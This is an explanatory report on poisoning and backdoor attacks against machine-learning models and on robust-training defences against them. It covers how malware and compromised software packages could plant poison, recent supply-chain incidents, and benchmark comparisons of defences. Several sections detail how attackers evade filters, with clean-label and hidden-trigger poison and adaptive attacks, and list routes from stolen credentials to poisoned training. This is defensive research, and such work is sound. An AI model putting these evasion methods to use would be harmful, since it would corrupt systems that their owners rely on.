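# Robust training as a defence against poisoning of AI models by malware

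## How malware can poison a model, and what robust training is

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. Someone who wants a spam filter collects a few hundred thousand emails, labels each as spam or not, and runs code that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Poisoning means altering the examples, the training code or the updates to those numbers so that the model learns something the attacker wants.

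Malware, meaning software that works against the owner of the computer it runs on, can give an attacker access to the machines where models are trained. It is also used as training data, because security companies train malware detectors (models that tell malicious programs from harmless ones) on the malicious files they collect. Research on poisoning began in this area of computer security. According to AI 100-2 E2025, a taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the first poisoning attacks targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms, in 2006, and spam filters, in 2008. Later attacks targeted classifiers of malware, malicious PDFs and Android apps (NIST, 2025).

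Robust training, one defence against poisoning, is a training procedure designed to produce a sound model even when some of the training data is malicious.

### Training, and where the poison enters

Most current models learn by gradient descent. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers, and $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ for the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on input $x$ when the correct answer is $y$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. At step $t$ the trainer draws a small batch $B_t$ of samples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

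$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{|B_t|} \sum_{(x,y) \in B_t} \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_t; x, y)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the move. A training run repeats this thousands or millions of times.

Training is vulnerable to poisoning because it averages the gradients of the samples in a batch, and one sample can shift an average by any amount. Suppose a model has a single parameter and a batch has 100 samples. Ninety-nine of them have a gradient of 1, so the parameter should go down. An attacker supplies the last one, which has a gradient of −199. The average is then (99 − 199)/100 = −1, and the parameter goes up by as much as it should have gone down. Real poison is usually less crude. Many samples with unremarkable gradients can all push the model slightly in the same direction throughout training, without any single step looking odd.

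Researchers usually write the attacker's task as one optimisation nested inside another. Let $D$ be the clean samples and $P$ the attacker's:

$$\max_{P} \; A(\theta^*(P)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(P) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y) \in D \cup P} \ell(\theta; x, y), \qquad |P| \le \varepsilon \, |D \cup P|$$

The trainer solves the inner problem by minimising the loss on the whole training set, including the poison. The attacker solves the outer problem by choosing $P$ to maximise the trained model's score on $A$, which measures whatever the attacker wants. The poisoning rate $\varepsilon$ is the share of training samples that the attacker controls.

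This problem is hard to solve exactly. The attacker has to train a model on each candidate $P$ to score it, and neural networks rarely reach a true minimum. Attackers therefore approximate, using shorter training runs or smaller stand-in models. This adds to the computation an attack needs, though only slightly for a small model.

A trainer who cannot keep $P$ out can still change the inner line, replacing plain loss minimisation with a procedure $T$ that gives suspicious or extreme samples less influence. The model is then $T(D \cup P)$, and every method of robust training is a choice of $T$. The formula assumes that the attacker picks only $P$ and does not alter $T$, but malware can break that assumption.

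### Three delivery routes

How much of the formula the attacker can change depends on how the malware gets in. The third route in the table involves shared training, also called federated learning. Many machines each train on their own data and send only their updates to a central server, which combines them into one model. An infected participant is one of these machines that malware controls.

| Delivery route | What the attacker controls | What the trainer still controls |
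|---|---|---|
| Malicious files that become training samples | The content of the submitted files, and sometimes their labels | All other samples, usually the labelling, the training code, the machines and the choice of $T$ |
| Malware on machines that store data or run training | On a storage machine, any sample or label the malware can overwrite. On a training machine, potentially the code, the gradients and the finished parameters as well | After a storage infection, the training procedure and any separate copy of the data. After a training-machine infection, only what runs or sits somewhere the malware cannot reach |
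| Infected participants in shared training | The updates those machines send, which may be any numbers at all, in every round | The rule for combining updates, the server, and a test set if the server holds one |

The middle row covers two situations. Malware that can only write to a data store allows a stronger version of the attack in the first row, because the attacker also controls labels, can poison a larger share of the data and can delete clean samples. If the malware can rewrite the training code, it can replace $T$ itself, and it no longer matters how good the trainer's choice of $T$ was.

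### What the attacker wants

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For poisoning, it is useful to divide attacks by goal, and each goal corresponds to a different $A$ in the formula above.

In an availability attack, the attacker wants to make the model useless, so $A$ is the model's error on ordinary inputs. This is the easiest kind of attack to notice, because accuracy falls for everybody.

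A targeted attack is aimed at a few specific inputs. An attacker might want a malware detector to pass one program and not care how it classifies anything else. The detector can misclassify that program and still do well on every test its owner runs.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. The attacker puts the trigger in the training data with the desired answer, then later adds it to any input that should produce that answer. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. This requirement is a real obstacle for most attackers but hardly one for malware writers, who also write the programs that the detector will later examine.

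NIST classes both targeted and backdoor attacks as violations of integrity. It also distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or modifies samples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the parameters directly. NIST finds model poisoning mostly in federated learning and in supply-chain attacks, where a supplier of model technology adds malicious code. Two other attacker capabilities on NIST's list matter for malware. "Label limit" covers attackers who cannot choose the labels on their samples. These attackers must use clean-label poisoning, in which every poisoned sample carries its correct label, so a person checking labels finds nothing wrong. "Source code control" covers attackers who alter the learning algorithm or a third-party library it depends on.

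The taxonomy treats attacks on the platforms that host AI systems as a matter for conventional cybersecurity. An infected training server fits both categories, because an ordinary break-in results in a poisoned model.

### The ByteDance case

The best-known allegation of sabotage inside a training system concerns ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In October 2024 the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who "maliciously interfered" with model training. It said the incident had not affected its commercial projects or large models, and that reports of 8,000 affected graphics processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars were seriously exaggerated, according to Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*. The next month ByteDance sued the former intern, accusing him of tampering with code to disrupt a research project's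 training because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. It demanded 8 million yuan (about US$1.1 million) and a public apology. He had denied wrongdoing throughout the company's investigation, according to Chen, in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*.

The court of first instance ordered the former intern to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, but rejected the company's 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). A few days earlier, 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) relayed that Bloomberg's reporters had seen a ruling for the same sum that also forfeited his wages. The former intern describes the 500,000 yuan as equal to his three years'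 pay plus some of the legal costs, so it is unclear whether the forfeited wages are in addition to that sum.

What he did is disputed. In a podcast interview in October 2026, he admitted using a program to make a colleague's jobs stop or hang, by his account about five times over some ten days. Former teammates then circulated a document alleging much more extensive interference, lasting about four months and affecting two projects. 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarises their claims that he altered training features and library code, and changed how the system sampled data and applied updates. He had not answered these claims when the article appeared.

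Whether this counts as poisoning depends on which account is right. If he only halted jobs, it doesn't, because a model learns nothing from a halted job. If the teammates are right, the changes reached the samples, the gradients and the update step, which are nearly all the terms in the gradient-descent formula. Even then, the alleged effect was failed training, which is an availability attack, and nobody has alleged that a model came out with a hidden behaviour. On either account, a person with legitimate access to the cluster wrote the code, so there was no outside malware.

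### Malware in AI software packages, 2026

In 2026, outsiders got malware onto AI developers' machines through the public registries from which programmers install software. LiteLLM, an open-source library that routes requests to language models from many providers, was affected twice.

On 24 March attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry for Python packages. They used an access token that had leaked through Trivy, a compromised security scanner, according to OSV's advisory *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026). LiteLLM's *Security Update* says the malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys (which open remote machines) and tokens for Kubernetes, which many companies use to run jobs across a cluster of machines. Researchers at Endor Labs found that it also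 installed a program that stayed on the machine and fetched further code, and that it tried to spread to every node of a Kubernetes cluster, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*.

The second compromise came on 21 October. Version 1.107.0 contained malware that stole credentials and loaded tools for running remote code, and it was on PyPI for under two hours, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). It was downloaded roughly 49,000 times in that time. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* reports that the project traced the breach to a key that was exposed in a configuration file in May and never revoked.

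Tensorlake, a platform on which developers run AI agents in isolated environments, was another target. On 8 October, attackers published a malicious release of its development kit, which researchers caught about eleven minutes later. By then the malware could already steal credentials and use them to republish infected versions of the victim's own packages, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). A related strain named "Hades" targeted bioinformatics and AI-themed packages on PyPI. SC World reported that the security company Socket counted 37 malicious files across 19 packages in the first wave and 23 further package versions in the next.

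None of these accounts describes an attacker altering training data, training code or a model's parameters. When reporters write of "poisoned" releases, they mean software containing malware, not poisoned models. The reports document only one use of stolen cloud keys, and it was commercial. Within about four and a half hours of the October release, the attacker was testing which AI models the keys could access, apparently to run them at the victims' expense. Such theft makes money quickly, which may be enough to explain why the attacker chose it over poisoning.

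However, the lack of reported poisoning is weaker evidence than it looks. Responders were looking for stolen secrets, and that search would not reveal a few thousand altered rows in a data store. In the October case, the attacker also deleted workflow records, which left investigators with less evidence.

And the stolen credentials could have opened the way to poisoning wherever they carried permission to write. What follows is inference from what such credentials do, not a report of anything that happened:

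- A cloud key with write access to storage lets its holder replace or relabel training samples.
- A token for a code repository lets its holder change the training script, or the script that prepares the data.
- A registry token lets its holder publish a new version of a library that a training job will install by itself. PyPI (2026) describes attackers doing this with ordinary malware, using tokens from one set of victims to compromise the next set of packages.
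- Control of a Kubernetes cluster lets its holder run code on the nodes that do the training.

In the October attack, the attacker used one such credential, an organisation owner's token, to switch off the protection on LiteLLM's main code branch, change the release workflow and point it at a lookalike repository whose name differed by a single hyphen. This produced manipulated packages with valid signatures, as IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* explains. The project had already hardened this pipeline after March. The same permissions would work on a company's training repository, which is often less well guarded than its release pipeline.

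### Cleaning, robust training and repair

A defender can act before, during or after training. In cleaning, which comes before training, the trainer removes duplicates, outliers and samples with doubtful labels or origins, then trains as usual on the remaining data. In repair, which comes after training, someone searches the model for signs of a backdoor, usually with a small set of trusted data, and retrains or removes the parts that seem responsible. Robust training acts during training by changing $T$.

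In practice, robust training overlaps with data cleaning. Some methods train the model partway, use its behaviour on each sample to identify and discard suspicious ones, then continue training. This report counts them as robust training because the decision about each sample depends on the training itself.

Each approach has a different weakness. Cleaning relies on poison looking different from clean data before any model is trained on it, and clean-label poisoning is designed to avoid that difference. In shared training, the server often has nothing to clean because it never sees the participants' data. Repair requires either a reason to suspect a model or the resources to examine every model. Robust training requires neither visible poison nor prior suspicion, but it applies to all samples, so it also impairs learning from clean ones. Rare but legitimate samples tend to look like poison,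 so a procedure that discounts poison will often discount them too.

### How to measure a defence

In a made-up example, a company trains a malware detector on 200,000 files, 1,000 of which came from an attacker, so the poisoning rate is 0.5%. The detector correctly classifies 9,700 of 10,000 test files that no one has tampered with, so its clean accuracy is 97%. The attacker then puts the trigger into 500 malicious programs, and the detector labels 450 of them as harmless. The attack success rate, which is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the trained model does what the attacker wants, is 90%.

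The 90% attack success rate needs a baseline. If a detector trained without any poison would have passed 40 of the 500 anyway, the attack did not cause 8 of those 90 percentage points. Clean accuracy needs a baseline too, because a defence that cuts the attack success rate to 5% but lowers clean accuracy from 97% to 85% has still made the detector useless. Lost accuracy matters especially in security work because most files on most computers are harmless, so even a small rise in the false alarm rate produces a great many false alarms. Testers measure the success of availability attacks by the loss of clean accuracy. For targeted attacks, they repeat the whole experiment with different targets and count how often the attacker succeeds.

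All these measurements cover only the attacks that someone thought to try. A certificate is stronger because it proves that, for a given input $x$ and a number $k$, the model would give the same answer on $x$ if it were trained on any dataset that differs from the real one in at most $k$ samples. The proof covers every attack within this limit, including those nobody has invented yet, but it assumes that the training code ran as written.

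Most defences are not proven to work. NIST observes that developers tend to adopt mitigations "because they appear to work in practice", and that new attacks may defeat them. Confidence in a defence therefore depends heavily on how hard the testers tried to break it. A fair test uses an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the poison to defeat it. In the two-level problem, this means putting the robust procedure $T$ in the inner line and having the attacker optimise $P$ against it. A test is weak if the attacker optimises $P$ against plain loss minimisation and the damage is then measured under $T$.

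Such an attacker knows the training algorithm, the model's architecture, and the defence with all its settings and thresholds. In NIST's category of white-box attacks, which includes adaptive ones, the attacker also knows the training data. It is reasonable to assume that the attacker does not know the random numbers the trainer will draw during the run, since those do not exist yet.

The delivery route should determine what the attacker may change. An attacker who submits files may choose their content freely, up to the stated poisoning rate, but may choose labels only if the real labelling process would allow it. This attacker may use any trigger and distribute the poison in any way, including so thinly that each sample stays under a threshold the attacker knows, but may not change the clean samples or the code. Infected participants in shared training may send arbitrary updates, coordinate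 and change tactics from round to round. In either setting, the tester should let the attacker retrain many times before committing to a final version, and should report the worst result for the defence rather than an average, because a real attacker can keep the best attempt.

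## Training that finds and discounts suspect samples

Robust training methods that look for poisoned samples score each sample by how a trained or partly trained model responds to it. The procedure $T$ then replaces the plain sum of losses with a weighted one:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Plain training gives every sample a weight $w_i$ of 1. A filter lowers the weight of a suspicious sample to 0, and Anti-Backdoor Learning makes it negative. The methods differ mainly in how they score samples. Each score relies on some difference between poisoned and clean data, and an attacker who knows the score can try to remove that difference.

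### Trimmed loss

Statisticians have used least trimmed squares since the 1980s to fit lines through data with outliers. Trimmed loss extends the idea to any model. The trainer decides what share $\alpha$ of the $n$ samples to keep, then minimises the loss over the parameters and over the choice of samples $S$ together:

$$\min_\theta \; \min_{S:\,|S| = \lfloor \alpha n \rfloor} \; \sum_{i \in S} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

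In *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2019), Shen and Sanghavi excluded suspect samples while training neural networks. They repeatedly selected the fraction $\alpha$ of samples with the lowest loss under the current model, then trained the model on that selection. This works if the clean samples are consistent with one another, so that a model fitted to the majority fits them well and the poison badly.

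Suppose the model is a single number, chosen to minimise the total squared distance to the data, which makes it the average. The clean data are 1, 2 and 3, so the correct answer is 2. If the attacker adds 100, the average rises to 26.5. The value 100 is furthest from that average, so trimming one sample removes the poison and returns the average to 2. If the attacker adds 3.5 instead, the average is 2.375 and the furthest sample is the clean 1. Trimming removes that sample and moves the average to 2.83, which is further from 2 than the untrimmed average was. Further rounds change nothing, because 1 is still the furthest of the four samples from the new average.

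In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed attacks to evade filters that remove suspect samples. They wrote the filters' limits into the attacker's optimisation as constraints, so that the poison did as much damage as possible within those limits. They also placed poisoned samples near one another so that each appeared to have ordinary neighbours. With 3% poison, the error of a spam filter rose from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%. The attacks got past filters based on training loss, nearest neighbours and singular value decomposition, the technique behind spectral signatures. The same filters stopped older attacks that did not account for them. The new attacks were availability attacks on simple models, so these error rates do not apply to backdoors in neural networks.

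Backdoors create a more basic problem for trimmed loss, because a network often fits backdoor poison better than clean data. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with 10% of the samples poisoned. They kept the half of the samples with the lowest loss, as trimmed loss would, and that half contained a higher share of poison than the full dataset.

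### Spectral signatures

A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, its internal features, before the last layer turns those into a prediction. Tran, Li and Madry, in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), looked for traces of a backdoor in these features. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset as usual.
2. For each label, collect the features $R(x_j)$ of all samples with that label and compute their average $\hat{R}$.
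3. Subtract $\hat{R}$ from each sample's features and stack the results into a matrix.
4. Use singular value decomposition to find the direction $v$ in which the rows of this matrix vary most.
5. Score each sample by how far it lies from the average along that direction, remove the highest scorers, and train a new model on the rest.

The score is

$$\tau_j = \left( (R(x_j) - \hat{R})^\top v \right)^2$$

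In an ordinary backdoor attack, the class labelled "ship" might contain real ships as well as dogs and cars with a trigger on them. The network must respond strongly to the trigger to classify those dogs and cars as ships, so their features should form a separate group. If poison makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the class and the averages of the two groups are a distance $\Delta$ apart, the gap adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance along the line between them. To be noticeable, this added variance must be large enough relative to the natural variance of the clean samples, $\sigma^2$. It exceeds $\sigma^2$ when $\Delta$ is above about $3.3\sigma$ for $\varepsilon = 10\%$, or about $10\sigma$ for $\varepsilon = 1\%$. An attacker can therefore make the poison harder to detect by using less of it or by bringing the groups closer together.

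In the original experiments, the method removed many, and often all, of the poisoned samples. The misclassification rate on triggered inputs fell to within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* argues that the signature is a barrier to attackers, who would have to rule it out or show that training never produces it.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) got past this method with correctly labelled poison whose features lie close to those of the target class. Of the 800 images, 100 were poison, and the researchers set the filter to flag 135 and told it which class to search. It still found no poison in most of the pairs of classes tested, and at best it found almost half.

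Qi and colleagues then asked whether separation in the features is avoidable in general, in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023). Their attacks put the trigger on some extra samples that keep their correct labels, so the trigger alone no longer reliably predicts the target class. This weakens the backdoor. To compensate, the attackers use different versions of the trigger in training and at test time, which also spreads the poisoned samples out. The attacks got past existing defences that search for a separate group in the features, which shows that attackers can avoid the separation common among backdoors.

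Researchers have also applied spectral signatures to program code and forecasting. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) uses the same steps on models of program code, where every attack configuration tested succeeded 100% of the time, even at a poisoning rate of 1%. In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 defences to models that predict future values of many parallel measurements, such as readings from traffic sensors. Spectral signatures barely improved on having no defence. The attacks altered 30% of the sensors at 3% of the time points, so a score for the whole sample mostly reflected the clean sensors.

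### Anti-Backdoor Learning

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li and colleagues started from the fact that networks learn many backdoors faster than they learn the real task. They note that an earlier work found the opposite, with networks more accurate on clean samples early in training, but only for simple BadNets attacks. BadNets, the classic backdoor, combines a small fixed patch on the image with a false label.

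Poisoned samples are easy to learn because they all share one pattern and one label, so their gradients add up. Clean samples of a class, such as ships, differ from each other, so their gradients partly cancel. Anti-Backdoor Learning uses this difference in three stages, which Zhao and Wressnegger describe as follows.

The trainer first runs 20 epochs (passes through the dataset) with an altered loss:

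$$\ell_{\text{LGA}} = \operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma) \cdot \ell$$

While a sample's loss $\ell$ is above the threshold $\gamma$, training lowers it as usual. Below $\gamma$ the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. This keeps the network from fitting the clean data too closely, and the poison should end up with the lowest losses. The trainer then isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. In the second stage the trainer continues on the remaining 99%. In the third, the trainer makes the network unlearn the isolated samples, raising their loss for five epochs. Writing $D_c$ for the remaining samples and $D_b$ for the isolated ones, the second and third stages together pursue

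$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_c}[\ell(\theta; x, y)] \; - \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_b}[\ell(\theta; x, y)]$$

The minus sign makes the model unlearn the isolated samples, whereas a filter would only remove them. At a poisoning rate of 10%, isolating 1% of the data leaves at least nine tenths of the poison in the training set, so removing the isolated samples would hardly help. Unlearning them can help because they share a trigger with the remaining poison.

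On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Zhao and Wressnegger measured attack success rates below 7% for five of six attacks. The exception was WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image as its trigger and still succeeded 56% of the time. Average clean accuracy dropped from 93.7% to 88.5%. On German traffic signs, WaNet succeeded 99.9% of the time. These results overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Zhao and Wressnegger tried six values of $\gamma$ and reported the best. A trainer who does not know whether the data is poisoned could not tell which value was best.

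WaNet also makes its poison slower to learn. It adds samples that carry similar distortions but have correct labels, so the network has to learn to tell the real trigger from the imitations. The Dynamic attack, also called IAB, uses imitations in the same way and generates a different trigger for each image. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dynamic succeeded 94% of the time against Anti-Backdoor Learning. Zhao and Wressnegger measured only 6% for the same attack and network, so the result depends heavily on the details of the set-up, perhaps including the choice of $\gamma$.

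In forecasting, the difference in speed disappears without any such effort by the attacker. Nguyen and colleagues found that the losses of poisoned and clean samples became nearly the same within the first few epochs, at least on the model and dataset they plotted. They suggest this happens because forecasting has no discrete labels, so the poison can't be tied to a single class, and because the training windows overlap, so poison in one window also appears in its neighbours.

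### Decoupled training

*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang et al., 2022) removes labels from the first part of training. In a dirty-label backdoor, the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned samples so that the network learns to link the trigger to the false label. The network cannot learn that link without labels. It should represent a photo of a dog with a small trigger patch much like other photos of dogs, so that the false label "ship" stands out later.

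The procedure, again as Zhao and Wressnegger describe it, begins with 1,000 epochs of self-supervised learning, in which the network learns features from the images alone. The trainer then adds the labels and trains only the last layer for ten epochs. A sample whose label disagrees with its features should be hard to fit at this point. The score is a mixture of two losses:

$$s(x, y) = -a \log p(y \mid x) + b\, C \, \bigl(1 - p(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

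Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the sample's label, $C$ is a constant, and $a$ and $b$ weight the two terms. Both terms grow as this probability falls. The trainer keeps the labels of the half of the samples with the lowest scores, removes the labels from the other half, and then trains the whole network on both. The unlabelled half still helps the network learn features, so removing only the labels wastes less data than deleting the samples.

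Unlike Anti-Backdoor Learning, which flags samples with a low loss, decoupled training flags those with a high loss. Both can be right because the networks have learned different things by the time the samples are scored.

Clean-label poison breaks the assumption that poisoned images don't match their labels. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests on CIFAR-10, a clean-label attack succeeded 100% of the time against decoupled training on both networks they tried. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, all six attacks did. For most attacks on Tiny-ImageNet, the half of the data that the method treated as clean was between 19% and 20% poison, compared with 10% for the whole dataset. That half therefore contained nearly all the poison, and a random split would have been better. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute this to the difficulty of learning good features for so many classes.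 Decoupled training is also slow, taking 19 hours on CIFAR-10 compared with about half an hour for ordinary training.

### Giving the backdoor somewhere else to go

Two newer designs assume that a network will learn a backdoor quickly and provide a separate place for it. In one, the trainer builds a second model that specialises in the backdoor and uses that model to find the poisoned samples. In the other, the trainer attaches a small extra branch to the network to learn the backdoor and removes the branch after training.

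Zhao and Wressnegger call their second-model design HARVEY. They argue that a backdoor is an easier task than recognising images, so a model of the backdoor is easier to get right than a model of clean data. They drop the logarithmic term from the score above and use only

$$r(x, y) = C \, \bigl(1 - p(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

HARVEY has four stages:

1. Train an ordinary model for 20 epochs. Treat the half of the samples with the lowest $r$ as probable poison.
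2. Start a new model and train it on the probable poison, then make it unlearn the probable clean samples. Score the whole dataset again with this model, count every sample with $r$ below $C/2$ as poison, and use the lower-scoring half of those for the next round. Repeat for 20 rounds.
3. Use the model from the first round to recover clean samples that the last round flagged by mistake. Most of these belong to the class that the attacker targets.
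4. Train the final model from scratch on everything judged clean.

A sample falls below the threshold $C/2$ when the backdoored model gives the sample's label a probability above one half. After many rounds of unlearning, that model should recognise little except the trigger.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the final filter caught 99.7% of the poisoned samples on average. About a third of what it discarded was clean, but the final model lost almost no accuracy. The whole procedure took 57 minutes, compared with 31 for ordinary training. On a dataset with no poison, accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points.

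The branch design of Zhu and colleagues, Trapping and Removing, runs a shallow path from the input to the classifier alongside the main network. They call this path a honeypot, the security term for a decoy. During training the prediction combines both paths:

$$P(x) = w_o P_o(x) + w_h P_h(x), \qquad w_o = \frac{E(P_o(x))}{E(P_o(x)) + E(P_h(x))}, \qquad w_h = 1 - w_o$$

$P_o$ is the main network's prediction, $P_h$ is the branch's, and $E$ is entropy, which is high when a prediction is uncertain. The less certain path gets the greater weight and therefore more of the training signal. This lets the main network learn the easy clean samples that the branch learns early.

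It also exposes the main network to the poisoned samples, which the branch predicts with confidence from early in training. Four extra loss terms counteract this. Two push apart the features and predictions of the two paths. A third pushes each path away from what the other learned in the previous epoch, and the last keeps the branch consistent with what it learned earlier. After training, the trainer deletes the branch.

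The branch and the main network started with equal gradients. Early in training, the branch's gradient on poisoned samples grew to more than 20 times the main network's for BadNets and more than 1,000 times for two clean-label attacks, while the ratio on clean samples stayed near one. The difference does not last, and without the extra terms the main network eventually learns the backdoor too.

Both sets of tests use ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, mostly at a poisoning rate of 10%. The table gives averages over six attacks in Zhao and Wressnegger's tests and over ten in those by Zhu and colleagues. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then clean accuracy.

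| Training method | Average over six attacks | Average over ten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.99% / 93.73% | 94.54% / 94.50% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 11.23% / 88.49% | 28.22% / 83.65% |
| Decoupled training | 73.04% / 91.46% | 21.15% / 88.02% |
| HARVEY | 0.85% / 93.56% | not tested |
| Trapping and Removing | not tested | 0.44% / 93.44% |

The new designs did about as well on other datasets. HARVEY's worst attack success rate on Tiny-ImageNet was 0.48%. Zhu and colleagues tested theirs on ImageNet-1K, which has 1.28 million photographs, by fine-tuning a pretrained vision transformer on poisoned data. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the design cut the attack success rate from 97.0% to 1.3%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 82%. Fine-tuning is an easier case than training from scratch, because the main network can already do the clean task before training on poisoned data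 begins.

However, a low attack success rate does not mean that the model classifies triggered inputs correctly. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the main network confidently assigns a poisoned image to a class that is neither the attacker's target nor the correct one. This error does not count towards the attack success rate.

The branch design is also sensitive to its settings. On a smaller network, where the standard branch has two blocks of layers, Zhu and colleagues tried one block, three blocks, and two blocks without the component that focuses on the most informative parts of the image. BadNets failed against every version, but WaNet and Dynamic, which had succeeded only about 1% of the time against the standard branch, succeeded between 65% and 88% of the time against these variants. Removing any one of the four extra loss terms also raised WaNet's success rate above 80%. Zhu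 and colleagues give a rule for sizing the branch from the main network, and it worked on several other networks. For new attacks, however, they advise starting from this rule and then adjusting the branch, and a trainer who has not detected an attack cannot tell what adjustment it requires.

HARVEY has a narrower version of the same problem. Raising its loss threshold $\gamma$ from 0.01 to 0.02 made the second model learn WaNet and Dynamic less well, and the filter started to sort samples wrongly, especially for Dynamic.

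### What happened when the designers attacked their own defences

Both designs depend on poison being easy to learn, so an adaptive attacker would try to make it hard. Zhu and colleagues built three such attacks, assuming the attacker knows the network's architecture and has all the clean data.

In the first attack, the attacker adjusted each poisoned image to keep a stand-in model uncertain about it, which should slow learning. This backdoor succeeded 99.99% of the time against ordinary training and 0% of the time against the defence. The second attack aimed to stop the branch from learning the poison. On the stand-in model, it cut the branch's attack success rate to 56% while the main network's stayed at 99.8%, but against the real defence it succeeded 0.01% of the time. The third attack made the features of poisoned samples resemble those of clean ones, and the defence cut its success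 rate from 81% to 1.9%.

These attacks were fairly weak. The attacker optimised the poison for only ten epochs, with three small steps per image, against a stand-in model trained with an ordinary loss. None of the attack formulas includes the four extra terms that provide most of the defence. The standard in the previous section requires the real procedure $T$ in the inner line of the optimisation, and the attacker never put it there.

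The results also support this. In the second attack, the branch still learned the poison early when the real defence ran, so the attack had failed to produce poison that the branch learns slowly. The authors attribute this to triggers transferring poorly to a freshly initialised network. That could be a real obstacle for attackers, or these attackers may have needed to train against many random initialisations. The ordinary WaNet and Dynamic attacks, which nobody designed against this defence, came closer to breaking it when the branch was the wrong size.

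Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY against a single adaptive attack. The attacker copies one clean image of an aeroplane many times, hoping that the second model will specialise in the copies and miss the poison. The attack failed, with a success rate of at most 2.6%, though clean accuracy dropped to between 88% and 92%. The attacker did not change the poison itself, so the test gives little evidence of how HARVEY handles poison that imitates the learning speed of clean data.

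Both sets of tests leave open whether the defences would fail against a stronger attacker, and the history of spectral signatures is a reason for caution.

### Backdoors and natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that no filter can detect backdoors in general, because without further assumptions about the data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature.

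A malware detector's training set might contain 500 harmless programs with the same unusual installer code. A software company may have written all 500, in which case the installer is a legitimate sign that a program is harmless. Or an attacker may have submitted them, planning to put the same installer on malware later. The files and labels could be identical in both cases, so a filter that uses only the dataset must produce the same result in both. Removing the files deletes useful data in the first case, and keeping them allows a backdoor in the second.

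Filtering can still work under this argument, but every filter that works relies on an assumption from outside the data. Much of the paper identifies these assumptions in existing defences. Spectral signatures rely on poison differing from the rest of its class in an unusual direction. Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on nothing legitimate being as easy to learn as the trigger. A watermark that appears only on photographs of ships would violate that assumption, because it is a natural feature that a network learns very quickly.

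Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on samples with that feature changes when the training set gains one more such sample. To estimate this, they train many models on random subsets of the data and work out how much each training sample affects the predictions on the others. They then look for a group of samples that strongly reinforce one another. The method has theoretical guarantees if the assumption holds. However, an attacker could use a weaker backdoor, though it would succeed less often, and some datasets contain natural features stronger than any trigger.

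The forecasting results of Nguyen and colleagues fit this argument. They rate defences from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no net benefit. Methods that relied on training loss alone averaged 0.497, while those that also had outside information, in the form of a small set of trusted clean data, averaged above 0.6. Nguyen and colleagues' own method scored above 0.8 without any trusted data, but it relies on attackers altering only some of the measurements and on how time windows overlap. These are structural assumptions of the kind Khaddaj and colleagues describe. A trainer can also avoid having to identify poison by limiting how far any sample can move the model, as gradient clipping does.

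### How researchers test these defences

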